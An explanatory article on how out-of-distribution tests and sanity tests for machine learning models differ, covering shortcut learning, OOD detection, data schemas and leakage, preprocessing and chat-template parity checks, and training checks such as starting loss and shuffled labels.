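# Out-of-distribution tests and sanity tests for machine learning models: what each detects and how to design both

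## What the two kinds of test ask of a model

A machine learning model can score well on ordinary test data and still fail an out-of-distribution (OOD) test or a sanity test. An OOD test runs the model on examples that differ systematically from its training examples but still have a well-defined right answer. A sanity test checks a condition that any correctly working system must meet, for example that the model's inputs have the same layout in use as they had in training.

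### Training data, test data and decision rules

A supervised model learns from training data, a collection of examples each labelled with the right answer. For an image classifier, the examples are pictures and the labels are words such as "cow" or "sheep". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The result is a decision rule that maps every possible input to an output. Developers don't write this rule themselves, and it is hard to work out from the internal numbers of a neural network, which passes its input through layers of weighted sums. They therefore judge the rule by its behaviour.

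The usual procedure is to set aside a random sample of the labelled examples before training, then count how many of them the trained model gets right. This guards against overfitting. A lookup table that stored every training picture with its label would score 100 per cent on the training data but be useless on any other picture, and its score on the held-out examples would reveal this.

The random split also has a drawback, which is that every regularity in the data, including the accidental ones, appears in both the training set and the test set. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 8,000 of 10,000 photographs to training and the other 2,000 to testing. If nine in ten of the cows in the full collection stand on grass, then about nine in ten of the cows in each set do too. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with regard to the training set.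 Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the term applies when the two sets share both the process that generates the data and the process that samples them, and that practitioners achieve this by randomising the split.

A test of this sort is an in-distribution test. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents and tested on new ones. The new sentences come from the same kind of text as the training data, so a good score doesn't show how well the system would translate a text message. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) goes further, arguing that held-out testing measures how well a training method captures the patterns in its data but guarantees nothing about the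 model's behaviour in deployment.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem that shows what an in-distribution test can miss. Each picture contained one white shape, a star or a moon, and the network had to name it. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network had three fully connected layers, so each pixel position had its own weights. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer went with the class, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

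The location rule isn't especially simple, since the network had to combine "left or right" with "top or bottom" to determine the class. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the same work, stresses that location and shape both solve the training problem, so there is no reason to expect the network to learn shape instead of location. People strongly prefer shape, but nothing in the data reflects that preference. Other network designs can favor different rules. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have learned this location rule.

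An OOD test rules out only the strategies that its change disrupts. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller than the stars, so a network could also tell them apart by counting white pixels. Changing the positions of the shapes would not expose such a network, because it would still answer correctly. The testers would have to vary the size of the shapes to detect it.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange all this as four sets of decision rules, each inside the one before:

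1. All possible rules, most of them worthless. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel gets no further than this set, because moons are white too.
2. Rules that fit the training data. The lookup table belongs here, along with every other overfitted rule.
3. Rules that also pass the in-distribution test. Location, pixel count and shape all qualify.
4. The intended solution, which in this case is shape. It keeps working when position and size change.

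A shortcut is a rule that is in the third set but not the fourth. It exploits a spurious correlation, an association between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Training accuracy is enough to eliminate the rules that belong only to the first set, and held-out accuracy eliminates the overfitted ones. Distinguishing shortcuts from rules in the fourth set requires a different kind of data.

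Designing an OOD test also requires deciding what the model is for, because which rule counts as intended is, in the words of Geirhos and colleagues, "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted to sort objects by size would consider counting pixels the intended rule and classifying by shape the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that for harder problems, people mostly cannot state the intended solution formally, which is why they use machine learning. The test's designer therefore has to make a judgement that the training data do not contain, and can usually make it only case by case, for example by deciding that a picture of a cow on a beach still shows a cow.

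Experimenters who work with animals have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats no longer seemed able to tell the colours apart. (The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, not a published experiment, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.) More runs in the same maze could not have shown which cue the rats used, because colour and smell always went together.

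### Separating strategies and checking necessary conditions

A little notation makes the point exact. Let P be the distribution that the training and test examples come from, let f be the intended rule and g a shortcut, and write acc_P(f) for the probability that f gives the right answer on an example from P. Then

|acc_P(f) − acc_P(g)| ≤ Pr_P[f(x) ≠ g(x)].

This holds because when f and g give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only examples on which they disagree can make their scores differ. If the two rules never disagree under P, the right-hand side is zero, and no in-distribution test can distinguish them, however many examples it contains. An OOD test replaces P with another distribution, Q, under which the rules disagree often. In the training arrangement of stars and moons, the location rule and the shape rule agree on every picture. If each shape instead appears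 in every corner equally often, the rules disagree on half of the pictures, and their scores differ by 50 percentage points.

Real data usually include a few cows on beaches, and some of these end up in the held-out set. But if the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers on only one example in twenty, using the shortcut can lower accuracy by at most five points, and a reader of the results will probably attribute the drop to hard pictures. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue more generally that a test that weights all examples equally is least sensitive to failures on the rare ones, and that a system with 99 per cent accuracy may still have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1 per cent.

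A sanity test checks something that must be true of any working system, whether its model has learned f, g or some third rule. A failure means that something is broken, but a pass gives no information about which rule the model has learned.

Suppose two image classifiers are meant to recognise farm animals. The first has learned to rely on the background. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so grass became a good predictor of "cow". Geirhos and colleagues describe networks like this, which misclassify a cow on a beach and may label a lush, hilly landscape with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. The classifier could still pass every sanity test, because its photographs load properly, its training ran correctly and it outputs valid labels. Photographs that show the animals without their usual backgrounds, or the backgrounds without the animals, would expose the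 problem.

The other classifier has correctly learned to recognise cows by their shape, but it receives its colour channels in the wrong order. A computer stores a colour picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Some software puts red first and some puts blue first. If the model learned from red-first pictures and the live system supplies blue-first ones, every red barn reaches the model as a blue barn. Because the fault is in the input rather than the learned rule, the loading code needs fixing, and collecting photographs of cows on beaches would not help.

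The channel fault can be hard to notice because green occupies the middle position in both orders, so grass stays roughly green. A grassy pixel with red, green and blue values of 80, 140 and 50 arrives as 50, 140 and 80, while a pale blue sky turns the colour of sand. A classifier may still label many meadow scenes correctly, though less reliably than it should. If the developers compute the held-out score with the original training code, which has the right order, that score will not change. It is much easier to check for the fault directly, by feeding a single pure red picture through the live system and seeing which of the three grids holds the large numbers. This check requires no labels and no theory about what the model has learned.

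The color channels must be in the same order in use as in training. A model trained on blue-first pictures, for example, works well on blue-first pictures. This requirement applies as much to a classifier that relies on grass as to one that relies on shape. The two faults can also occur together, in which case poor accuracy on a beach photograph would not by itself show which one caused it.

"Sanity test" has no standard definition, and people use the phrase for almost any quick check they run before trusting a result. Here it means a check of a condition that any correctly working system must meet, whatever strategy the model has learned. The beach photographs are not a sanity test by this definition, although their designers would like every model to pass. A classifier that relies on grass fails them even when every part of the system works correctly.

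In software engineering, the closest equivalent of a sanity test is the unit test, in which a developer who knows how a small piece of code should behave isolates it and checks it for particular failures. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want machine learning to adopt unit testing, but they define it broadly enough to include adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. In the terms used here, those are closer to OOD tests. Sanity tests share the pass-or-fail form of unit tests. The red picture either fills the red grid or it doesn't, and a single failure is enough to act on, whereas an OOD test normally yields an accuracy that someone has to interpret.

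### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is defined very loosely. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* applies it to every generalisation problem that is not in-distribution. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise definitions based only on a difference in distribution. They worry that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separate four meanings of the term: transformed-distributions, related-distributions, complement-distributions and synthetic-distributions.

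Going by the names, a transformed distribution is the familiar data after some alteration. ImageNet-C, which Geirhos and colleagues list as an OOD benchmark, applies 15 kinds of corruption to standard test photographs. A related distribution comes from a similar source, such as X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on such scans because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token in the image. A complement distribution would contain what the training data leave out, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier for cows and sheep. A synthetic distribution would consist of artificial inputs, such as the abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty.

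These differ enough that success on one is weak evidence about the others. A classifier that handles blurred images may still fail on scans from a new hospital. They also differ in whether a correct answer exists. A blurred cow is still a cow, and a scan from a new hospital either shows pneumonia or doesn't. Neither "cow" nor "sheep" is a correct label for the aeroplane, so the classifier's accuracy on aeroplanes is meaningless. Only some manufactured inputs have a correct answer. A star drawn in an unusual corner has one, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that white noise does not. An OOD test in the sense used here needs examples with a correct answer.

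### Testing on unusual data and detecting it

The aeroplane matters to a neighbouring field, OOD detection, whose name causes much confusion. An OOD test measures whether the model gives right answers on shifted data, while an OOD detector is an extra component that tries to flag inputs the model should not answer at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes the popular method of training an ordinary classifier and then examining its uncertainty, its internal features or its logits, the raw scores it gives to each class before choosing one.

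*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) writes the detector as a threshold. A function g assigns each input a score, and the detector returns IN if the score is at most some value γ and OUT if it is higher. A common choice of score is the energy,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k. If a classifier with two classes gives an input the logits 10 and 0, the energy is about −10. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the energy is about −1.2. With γ at −5 the detector accepts the first input and flags the second. At no point does it check whether the label was right.

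Benchmarks for detectors reflect this purpose. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of such benchmarks, defines OOD samples as ones that should share no labels with the training data. One of its benchmarks uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the training data and takes some of its OOD samples from CIFAR-10, a similar set with different classes. An OOD test, by contrast, needs shared labels, because without them the model's answers could not be marked right or wrong.

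Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift and a change in the appearance of known classes covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection, counts inputs with only covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. By that convention a cow on a beach is in-distribution, whereas for anyone testing for the grass shortcut it is the standard example of an OOD input. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who takes a result from one literature into the other will misread it.

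*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) objects that detection benchmarks do not specify which type of shift they are meant to capture. It argues that detectors for new categories and detectors for new conditions are both useful. The first could flag a bicycle when the system has no such category, and the second could flag that night has fallen and that performance on familiar categories may drop. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that the standard datasets differ from the training data in arbitrary ways and that the best methods already score almost perfectly on them.

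Even a near-perfect detector would leave the grass shortcut in place. If it flags only new classes, it will correctly let the cow on the beach through, because cows are a known class, and the classifier will then get the cow wrong. Guerin et al. (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, ran extensive experiments on popular datasets and concluded that good detection results can give a false impression of safety. They prefer to judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, and these also occur on inputs with nothing unusual to detect.

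## Sanity tests of data and preprocessing

Swapped colour channels are a fault of preprocessing, the steps that turn raw data into the numbers a model receives. Most such faults produce no error message, so developers have to check each step. Suppose several clinics pool their records to train a model that predicts whether a skin lesion is malignant. Each record contains a colour photograph, a patient number, the patient's age, the width of the lesion in millimetres, a doctor's note and a biopsy result, which is the label.

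### The raw record

The first checks need only the table of fields. SE-ML's *Use Sanity Checks for All External Data Sources*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, suggests starting with data types, missing values, minimum and maximum values, and histograms. Developers can write such rules as a schema, which a program applies to every new record. For example, Google's machine learning course includes a rule that a user's rating must lie between 1 and 5 and another that a categorical field may hold only values from a fixed list. The schema for the skin records might require an age between 0 and 120 and a width above zero. It should also treat the patient number as text, because a program that reads it as a quantity would treat "0417" and "417" as the same patient.

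Range checks can miss unit errors. If a clinic records lesion widths in centimetres instead of millimetres, it will enter an 8 mm lesion as 0.8, which is also a possible width in millimetres. Every value passes, and the error shows only in the clinic's median, which is about a tenth of the other clinics' medians. Range checks can also miss placeholders for missing values. If a clinic's software records an unknown age as 999, the check rejects it, but a 0 passes because newborns have an age of 0. Comparing the share of zeros across clinics would expose this error.

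*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist from Google engineers, suggests setting the limits in a schema by computing statistics from the training data and then adjusting them with knowledge of the subject. It adds that writing down expectations before looking at the data may help to avoid anchoring on what the data happen to contain. This matters because a schema copied from faulty training data will accept the same fault in later data.

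A record can also pass every rule and still carry another patient's label. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, tested a measuring model on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe, using each patient's hospital measurement as the reference. They first traced the skull by hand in all 28 usable images. The tracing differed from the hospital figure by at least 17 per cent in ten images and by 8 per cent or less in the other eighteen. They concluded that the ten records did not belong to their images and left them out of the accuracy figures. Any cut-off between 8 and 17 per cent would have excluded the same ten.

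### Uncertain and sparse readings

Many measurements come with an error estimate, which a yes-or-no range check ignores. Suppose a household's electrical load must stay below 10 kilowatts and the meter reads 10.2, with a standard deviation of 2. The check flags a violation, although there is a 46 per cent chance that the true load is under the limit.

*SOUND* (Stolte, Sadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for series of such readings. Each constraint is a function that returns true or false for a stretch of data, and the checker evaluates it on many resampled versions of that stretch. For a single reading, each version adds a random error drawn from the reading's uncertainty. For a window of readings whose order doesn't matter, the checker also draws readings with replacement, so a window with few readings gives more variable results. When order matters, it draws blocks of √n consecutive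 readings from a window of n, which preserves short patterns.

The checker then estimates the probability that the constraint holds. It starts from a flat prior, and after s successes in k versions its estimate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + k − s). If the whole 95 per cent credible interval lies above 0.5, the constraint counts as satisfied, and if the whole interval lies below 0.5, as violated. If neither happens before a set maximum number of versions, the result is "inconclusive". Clear cases finish quickly. Five successes in a row are enough, because they put the lower end of an equal-tailed interval at 0.025^(1/6), or about 0.54. But stopping this early gives a borderline case many chances to be decided by luck. In one comparison by Stolte and colleagues, a false violation appeared with a 90 per cent interval but not with a 99 per cent one.

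The evaluation of SOUND used smart-meter data and gamma-ray measurements of more than 40 astronomical sources. The constraints included a plausible range, a running total that must not fall, and a nonzero standard deviation, since zero would indicate a frozen instrument. On the astronomical data, plain checks that ignored uncertainty agreed with SOUND at a rate of 0.634 for satisfied outcomes and 0.161 for violated ones. They also gave a definite answer in the 27.8 per cent of cases that SOUND classed as inconclusive. These comparisons used SOUND's own results as the reference, so they don't measure how often SOUND was right.

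A third outcome is still worth having, because a false alarm makes someone debug a working pipeline. For one of the astronomical constraints, Stolte and colleagues traced about 28 per cent of the switches between "satisfied" and "violated" to a change in data quality, such as larger error bars, rather than a change in the values. The extra computing reduced the readings processed per second by 5 per cent for the meters and 24 per cent for the telescope data.

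### Duplicates, splits and leakage

Once the fields are sound, the developers should search for duplicate records before dividing the data into training and test sets. If both sets contain a copy of the same record, the model is tested on an example whose answer it has already seen. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing files, but other duplicates take more work. For example, Gao and colleagues found one fetus entered under two patient numbers.

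Different photographs of the same patient can inflate the test score almost as much as duplicates if some are in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose each patient has three photographs and the developers randomly assign 80 per cent of all photographs to training. For any test photograph, the chance that at least one of the patient's other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. The model can then score well by recognising skin from the training photographs. Assigning all of a patient's photographs to the same set prevents this, and the sanity test is to check that no patient number appears in both sets.

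The right unit for splitting the data depends on how people will use the model. If the clinics want predictions for new patients, they must split by patient. Google gives nearly the opposite advice for search queries, because a live system will receive many queries that were in its training data, and a test set that excluded them would be artificially hard.

Shared patients are one form of leakage, which occurs when the model receives information that would not be available at prediction time, or when test examples also appear in the training set. Filling in missing values can also cause leakage. If the developers replace unknown widths with the average over all records, that average includes the test records. They should compute it from the training set alone, and can verify this by altering the test records and confirming that the training inputs stay the same. For forecasts, they should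 also check that no test record is older than the training data.

Some leakage comes from a single field. Google describes a hypothetical cancer model that does very well in testing because one input is the name of the hospital, and some hospitals specialise in cancer. It does very badly in use because new patients have not yet been assigned a hospital. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a published model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. No program can decide in general which fields are legitimate, so someone who knows the clinic has to check when each field's value becomes known.

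Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews of such errors across 17 scientific fields, covering 294 affected papers. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which they last updated in May 2024, has 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers. The rise reflects more reviews, so it is not evidence that researchers have become more careless. Of the 648 papers, 156 come from one review of legal prediction, which examined 171 papers.

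The counts also don't give a rate for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found problems. Those reviews differ widely: one in radiology found faults in 39 of 50 papers and one in neuroimaging in 18 of 122. They call their total a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But they define leakage more broadly than this report does. Their eight types include a test set drawn from the wrong population, for example from one region when the claim covers others. Finding that fault requires an OOD test.

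Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil war prediction gives the clearest evidence of how leakage affects results. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had reused a data set with that flaw, and a fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

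### Dividing by 255 twice

In each skin photograph, the red, green and blue values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Image models usually receive smaller numbers centred near zero. A common recipe divides each value by 255, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) lists the usual constants, which for the red channel are 0.485 and 0.229. A red value v therefore becomes

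z = (v/255 − 0.485) / 0.229.

For v = 128 this gives (0.502 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 0.07. If the image-loading library already divides by 255 and the developers' code does so again, the 128 becomes 0.00197 before the subtraction, and the result is about −2.11.

| Red value | Divided by 255 once | Divided by 255 twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | −2.12 | −2.12 |
| 128 | 0.07 | −2.11 |
| 255 (full) | 2.25 | −2.10 |

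The full range of red values now falls within 0.02 of a single value, and the same happens to green and blue. A model trained on correctly scaled pictures therefore receives every photograph as almost uniformly black. The file on disk is correct, so it will pass a schema check for raw data. For this reason, Google recommends separate unit tests for the processed values, such as checking that scaled numbers fall in their proper range or that standardised ones average zero. Here, printing the smallest and largest numbers in a processed batch of photographs would be enough to reveal the error.

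If the double division occurs only in the live system, accuracy there will collapse and someone will investigate. It is harder to notice when the training and test data share the fault. Write z for the correct number and z′ for the faulty one. Then

z′ = z/255 − 2.11,

so each correct number corresponds to exactly one faulty number and no information has gone. A network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. With weights 255 times larger and an adjusted constant, it produces the same output from z′ as the original layer does from z. For every decision rule on correct pictures there is thus a rule on faulty pictures that gives the same answers, and its training, validation and test accuracy are all identical. (Training may be slower to find it, since the useful variation in the input is so small.) The trouble starts when another team writes the serving code and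 scales the pictures properly.

Breck and colleagues warn that faults in features "may be almost impossible to detect" once training and test data both contain them. The same is true of colour channels that are reversed in both.

Other shared faults destroy information and lower the score, but developers may not notice if they have no better score for comparison. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compared two ways of preparing pictures of cuneiform signs, each applied consistently. A standard network reached an accuracy of 58.72 per cent when the whole picture was resized, but only 33.99 per cent when the pictures were cropped and the training ones randomly mirrored. A team that had tried only the second method might have attributed the low accuracy to the difficulty of reading cuneiform. Cropping can cut off part of a sign, and mirroring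 may change which sign it is, though the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Parity tests

When preprocessing differs between training and use, engineers call it training-serving skew. Google distinguishes two kinds. In schema skew, the incoming data change format, as when a clinic switches from millimetres to centimetres. In feature skew, different code computes the model's inputs, as when a server divides by 255 twice. Breck and colleagues explain that training and serving use different code because training code tends to be flexible and slow, since people experiment with it, while serving code has to be fast. A newly added input also has no history, so engineers reconstruct its past values from other stored data, probably with separate code.

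In a parity test, the developers run a few stored reference inputs through both the training code and the serving code and compare the numbers that would enter the model. The pure red picture that reveals swapped channels can also reveal scaling faults. With the ImageNet constants, each of its pixels should become 2.25, −2.04 and −1.80. If the server produces −2.12, −2.04 and 2.64, it has reversed the channels. If it produces −2.10, −2.04 and −1.80, it has divided by 255 twice. The developers should work out at least one such triple by hand, because comparing the two programs' outputs won't reveal a fault they share.

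For a system already in use, Breck and colleagues recommend logging a sample of live inputs with identifiers and recomputing the same examples with the training code. The values should match exactly, and the team should count how many features differ and in how many examples. Where this isn't possible, they suggest comparing summary statistics of the live and training data, such as the minimum, the average and the share of missing values. This comparison doesn't need matched examples, but someone must tune the alarm thresholds, and a real change in the patients can trigger an alarm.

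The font-classification project took a simpler approach and put all its preprocessing in one function that every deployment calls. This removes the second version of the code but not every difference between machines. *SysNoise* (2023) measured such differences on more than 20 models and found that tiny mismatches between systems can add up to a noticeable effect. Common remedies, such as training on altered examples, did little to reduce it. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Cidon et al. on mobile devices, in which 14 to 17 per cent of images received different classifications on one or more devices. Compression formats and the devices' own image processing contributed to the differences. The reference inputs should therefore enter the live system as early as possible, as camera files rather than decoded pixels.

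Resizing is worth testing with its own reference picture, because its faults may not show on the training data. The hospital images that Gao and colleagues used for training have the same proportions as the network's input, 1.5 times as wide as they are high, so stretching them to fit is the same as shrinking them with their proportions intact. The handheld probe produces upright images, and stretching those squashes the fetal head to less than half its proper length along one axis. On 18 patients scanned with the handheld probe, the average error was 49.45 mm with stretching and 16.12 mm with a method that kept the proportions, compared with 2.34 mm on held-out hospital images.

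Resizing caused 33 mm of the 47 mm gap between the first and last of these figures, but a reader who saw only those two would blame the low-cost probe for all of it. (Gao and colleagues put resizing's share at about a third, but subtracting their figures gives about 70 per cent.) The stretched images gave too small a measurement in every case, which pointed to a geometric fault. The remaining gap is real, although part of it reflects disagreement between the hospital record and the handheld images, since human measurements on those images also differed from the record.

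### Tokens and chat templates

A tokenizer cuts the doctor's note into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a whole number from a fixed vocabulary. A mismatched tokenizer can produce numbers that pass a range check but stand for different pieces of text. The parity test stores a few notes with their correct token numbers and requires the tokenizer's output to match them exactly, since tokenization involves no rounding.

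Text for a chat model goes through one more step, in which a chat template adds special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a program for serving models. The benchmark measured tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. The model made 1,286 valid calls in 4,000 requests on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

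vLLM had silently dropped a template option, so the prompt stopped after the user's message without the marker that opens the model's turn. It had also converted empty messages into lists, and the template printed the lists' brackets and quotation marks into the prompt. A third fault lay in the code that read the model's calls, which rejected small departures from the official format. The engineer isolated the first fault by building the prompt separately and sending it in directly, which cured most of the failures. After the repairs the count of valid calls rose to 971 according to the text, or 1,007 according to the results table. Some of the remaining failures had another cause, because the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's own service blocks.

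Other measured effects are smaller, and not all favour the official template. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) found that leaving it out lowered two models' scores on questions about supplied facts by 5.5 and 6.0 percentage points, and that accidentally doubling some special markers lowered one of those models' scores by another 1.5. But in *CaLLM* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.21 with its official template and 0.31 with a generic one on one collection of tasks, and about the same with either on another. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, and the official template lowered accuracy for all six.

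The live system must send the same tokens as the system the developers evaluated. *Knowledge Packs* recommends checking that the two sequences are identical byte for byte before drawing any conclusion from a comparison. Checking that the prompt uses the official template is a poor sanity test, because a working system can perform better without that template.

The same comparison should include the settings that control how a model picks its words, such as temperature, which sets how random each choice is. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studied a method that returns a set of possible answers and adjusts the set's size so that it contains the right answer about as often as the user specifies. On a test of general knowledge, the sets contained the right answer 90.1 per cent of the time when the model ran with the same settings as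 during adjustment. When the settings differed, the figure was 84.2 per cent on average and 71.9 per cent for the worst pairing.

Someone using a model hosted by another company usually cannot see the tokens that the server builds, so they have to compare behaviour instead. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends a stored set of prompts to an outside provider's copy of Kimi K2 and compares its tool calls with Moonshot's own. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a wider set of tests, which Moonshot built after users reported odd benchmark scores. Many of those reports came from wrong settings, so the tests check settings before running benchmarks, including one chosen to test image preprocessing. These tests are less informative than a comparison of inputs, because a difference in behaviour shows that something is wrong but not where.

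### The ML Test Score and the teams behind it

*The ML Test Score* contains 28 tests in four groups of seven, for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. In the data group, Breck and colleagues ask that

- a schema records what each feature should look like;
- every feature improves the predictions;
- no feature costs more than it is worth;
- features obey the project's own rules, such as a ban on using age;
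- the pipeline protects private data;
- the team can add new features quickly;
- all code that creates features has tests.

Only some of these are sanity tests in the sense used here. A system can work correctly even if one of its model's features is useless or the team takes a year to add a new feature. Two of the monitoring tests fit the definition better. One checks that live inputs match the schema, and the other checks that training and serving code compute the same values.

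A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically. Its final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so good monitoring cannot make up for untested data. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that each test was in place at 80 per cent of them or fewer. They describe comparing training and serving values as perhaps the "most important and least implemented" test, although differences between these values had caused production failures for many teams. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file that created its input features had no tests. Several others had assumed that the larger team supplying their data would notice any problem.

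The interviews covered one company in or before 2017 and relied on teams' self-reports, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere or today. Teams that worked only with images or sound felt many of the data tests did not apply to them. Breck and colleagues reply that these teams should still inspect their raw data by hand, because they may find problems such as backgrounds that match the label suspiciously well.

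## Sanity tests of training and predictions

A training program can contain a bug even when its inputs are correct. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy warns that such bugs rarely stop the program, and that the network usually still trains but works a bit worse. Suppose a developer mirrors some training pictures to create more examples but forgets to swap the labels "left" and "right". The network can learn to detect the mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them, so it may still score well. Developers look for bugs like this by working out what a correct program should do in a simple case and checking that theirs does the same.

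### The starting loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. Before training, a network that must choose between K equally common classes should give each of them a probability of about 1/K, so its loss should be close to

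−ln(1/K) = ln K.

This is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. Karpathy recommends checking the value before training begins.

The size of the error can help identify the bug. If the program adds up the losses of a batch of 32 examples instead of averaging them, a ten-class network starts with a loss of 73.7. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) describes an automatic check for this bug, which duplicates the batch and tests whether the loss doubles. Starting weights that are too large also raise the loss, because they make the network confident in arbitrary answers. A starting loss far below ln K is suspicious too, because when the classes are balanced, guesses unrelated to the labels cannot average less than ln K except by luck. A ten-class network that starts at 0.23 probably has a mistake in its loss formula, such as an extra division by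 ten.

For unbalanced classes, Karpathy advises setting the network's final constant so that its first predictions match the known proportions. If one skin lesion in ten is malignant, the constant should be ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and the loss should start at

−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.33.

A network whose loss starts at 0.69 isn't broken, but it will spend its first steps learning that most lesions are benign. If the loss is still 0.33 after training, the model has learned nothing from the photographs.

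### Fitting one batch

Karpathy's next check is to train on a handful of examples, as few as two, until the loss reaches its lowest possible value, usually zero. Memorisation is the goal here, since a network that can't memorise two photographs is unlikely to learn from ten thousand. If the loss doesn't get that low, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be badly wrong, or the steps may go in the wrong direction and increase the loss. Before looking for a bug, the developers should check that the batch doesn't contain the same photograph with two different labels, because no network could fit both.

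Ben Braiek and Khomh require 100 per cent accuracy on the batch, or errors of about 0.001 if the outputs are quantities. They also raise an alarm if the loss falls smoothly below 0.00001, because regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) should normally prevent this when it is switched on.

This check can't detect a data loader that pairs photographs with the wrong labels, because the network will memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones. Ben Braiek and Khomh use full training to look for one form of this bug, in which the loader shuffles the photographs but not the labels before each pass through the data. Each pass then starts with new false pairings, so the loss on the first batch never improves from one pass to the next.

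### Shuffled labels

In another check, the developers randomly reassign the labels among the training records so that the model has nothing useful to learn. They then retrain the model and score it on the untouched test records. The score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the test labels are affecting the score by some route other than learning, for example because the scoring program compares the test labels with themselves.

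With K balanced classes, chance accuracy is 1/K. But if one lesion in ten is malignant, a model that always predicts "benign" is right 90 per cent of the time. It's better to average the accuracies on benign and malignant lesions, which gives 50 per cent for any constant prediction. With 100 test records of each kind, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 54 per cent is no cause for concern.

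The check detects different faults depending on which labels the developers shuffle. Shuffling the training labels won't expose a leaked field, such as the blood pressure drugs in the model that Kapoor and Narayanan criticised, because it also breaks the link between the drugs and the label. Shuffling all the labels before the pipeline starts can reveal code that uses the test labels to select inputs. To find patients who are in both the training and test sets, the developers can give all of each patient's photographs the same random label, then train and score the model on these labels. The labels depend only on who the patient is, so a score above chance means that the sets share patients.

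### Simple baselines

Karpathy also suggests replacing all the inputs with zeros and retraining. The model should do worse than it does with real inputs, and if it doesn't, it isn't using them. (A blind baseline, by contrast, withholds only the part of the input that the task should require.)

A linear predictor, which adds up weighted inputs, is harder to beat. Karpathy recommends building the first version of a pipeline around a model this simple, because it leaves little room for mistakes. If a neural network then fits the training data worse than the linear predictor, its training probably has a fault, since most networks can represent a linear predictor. A tie on the test data is much weaker evidence of a fault, because the data may contain little that a linear predictor can't learn. This may have been true of the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected.

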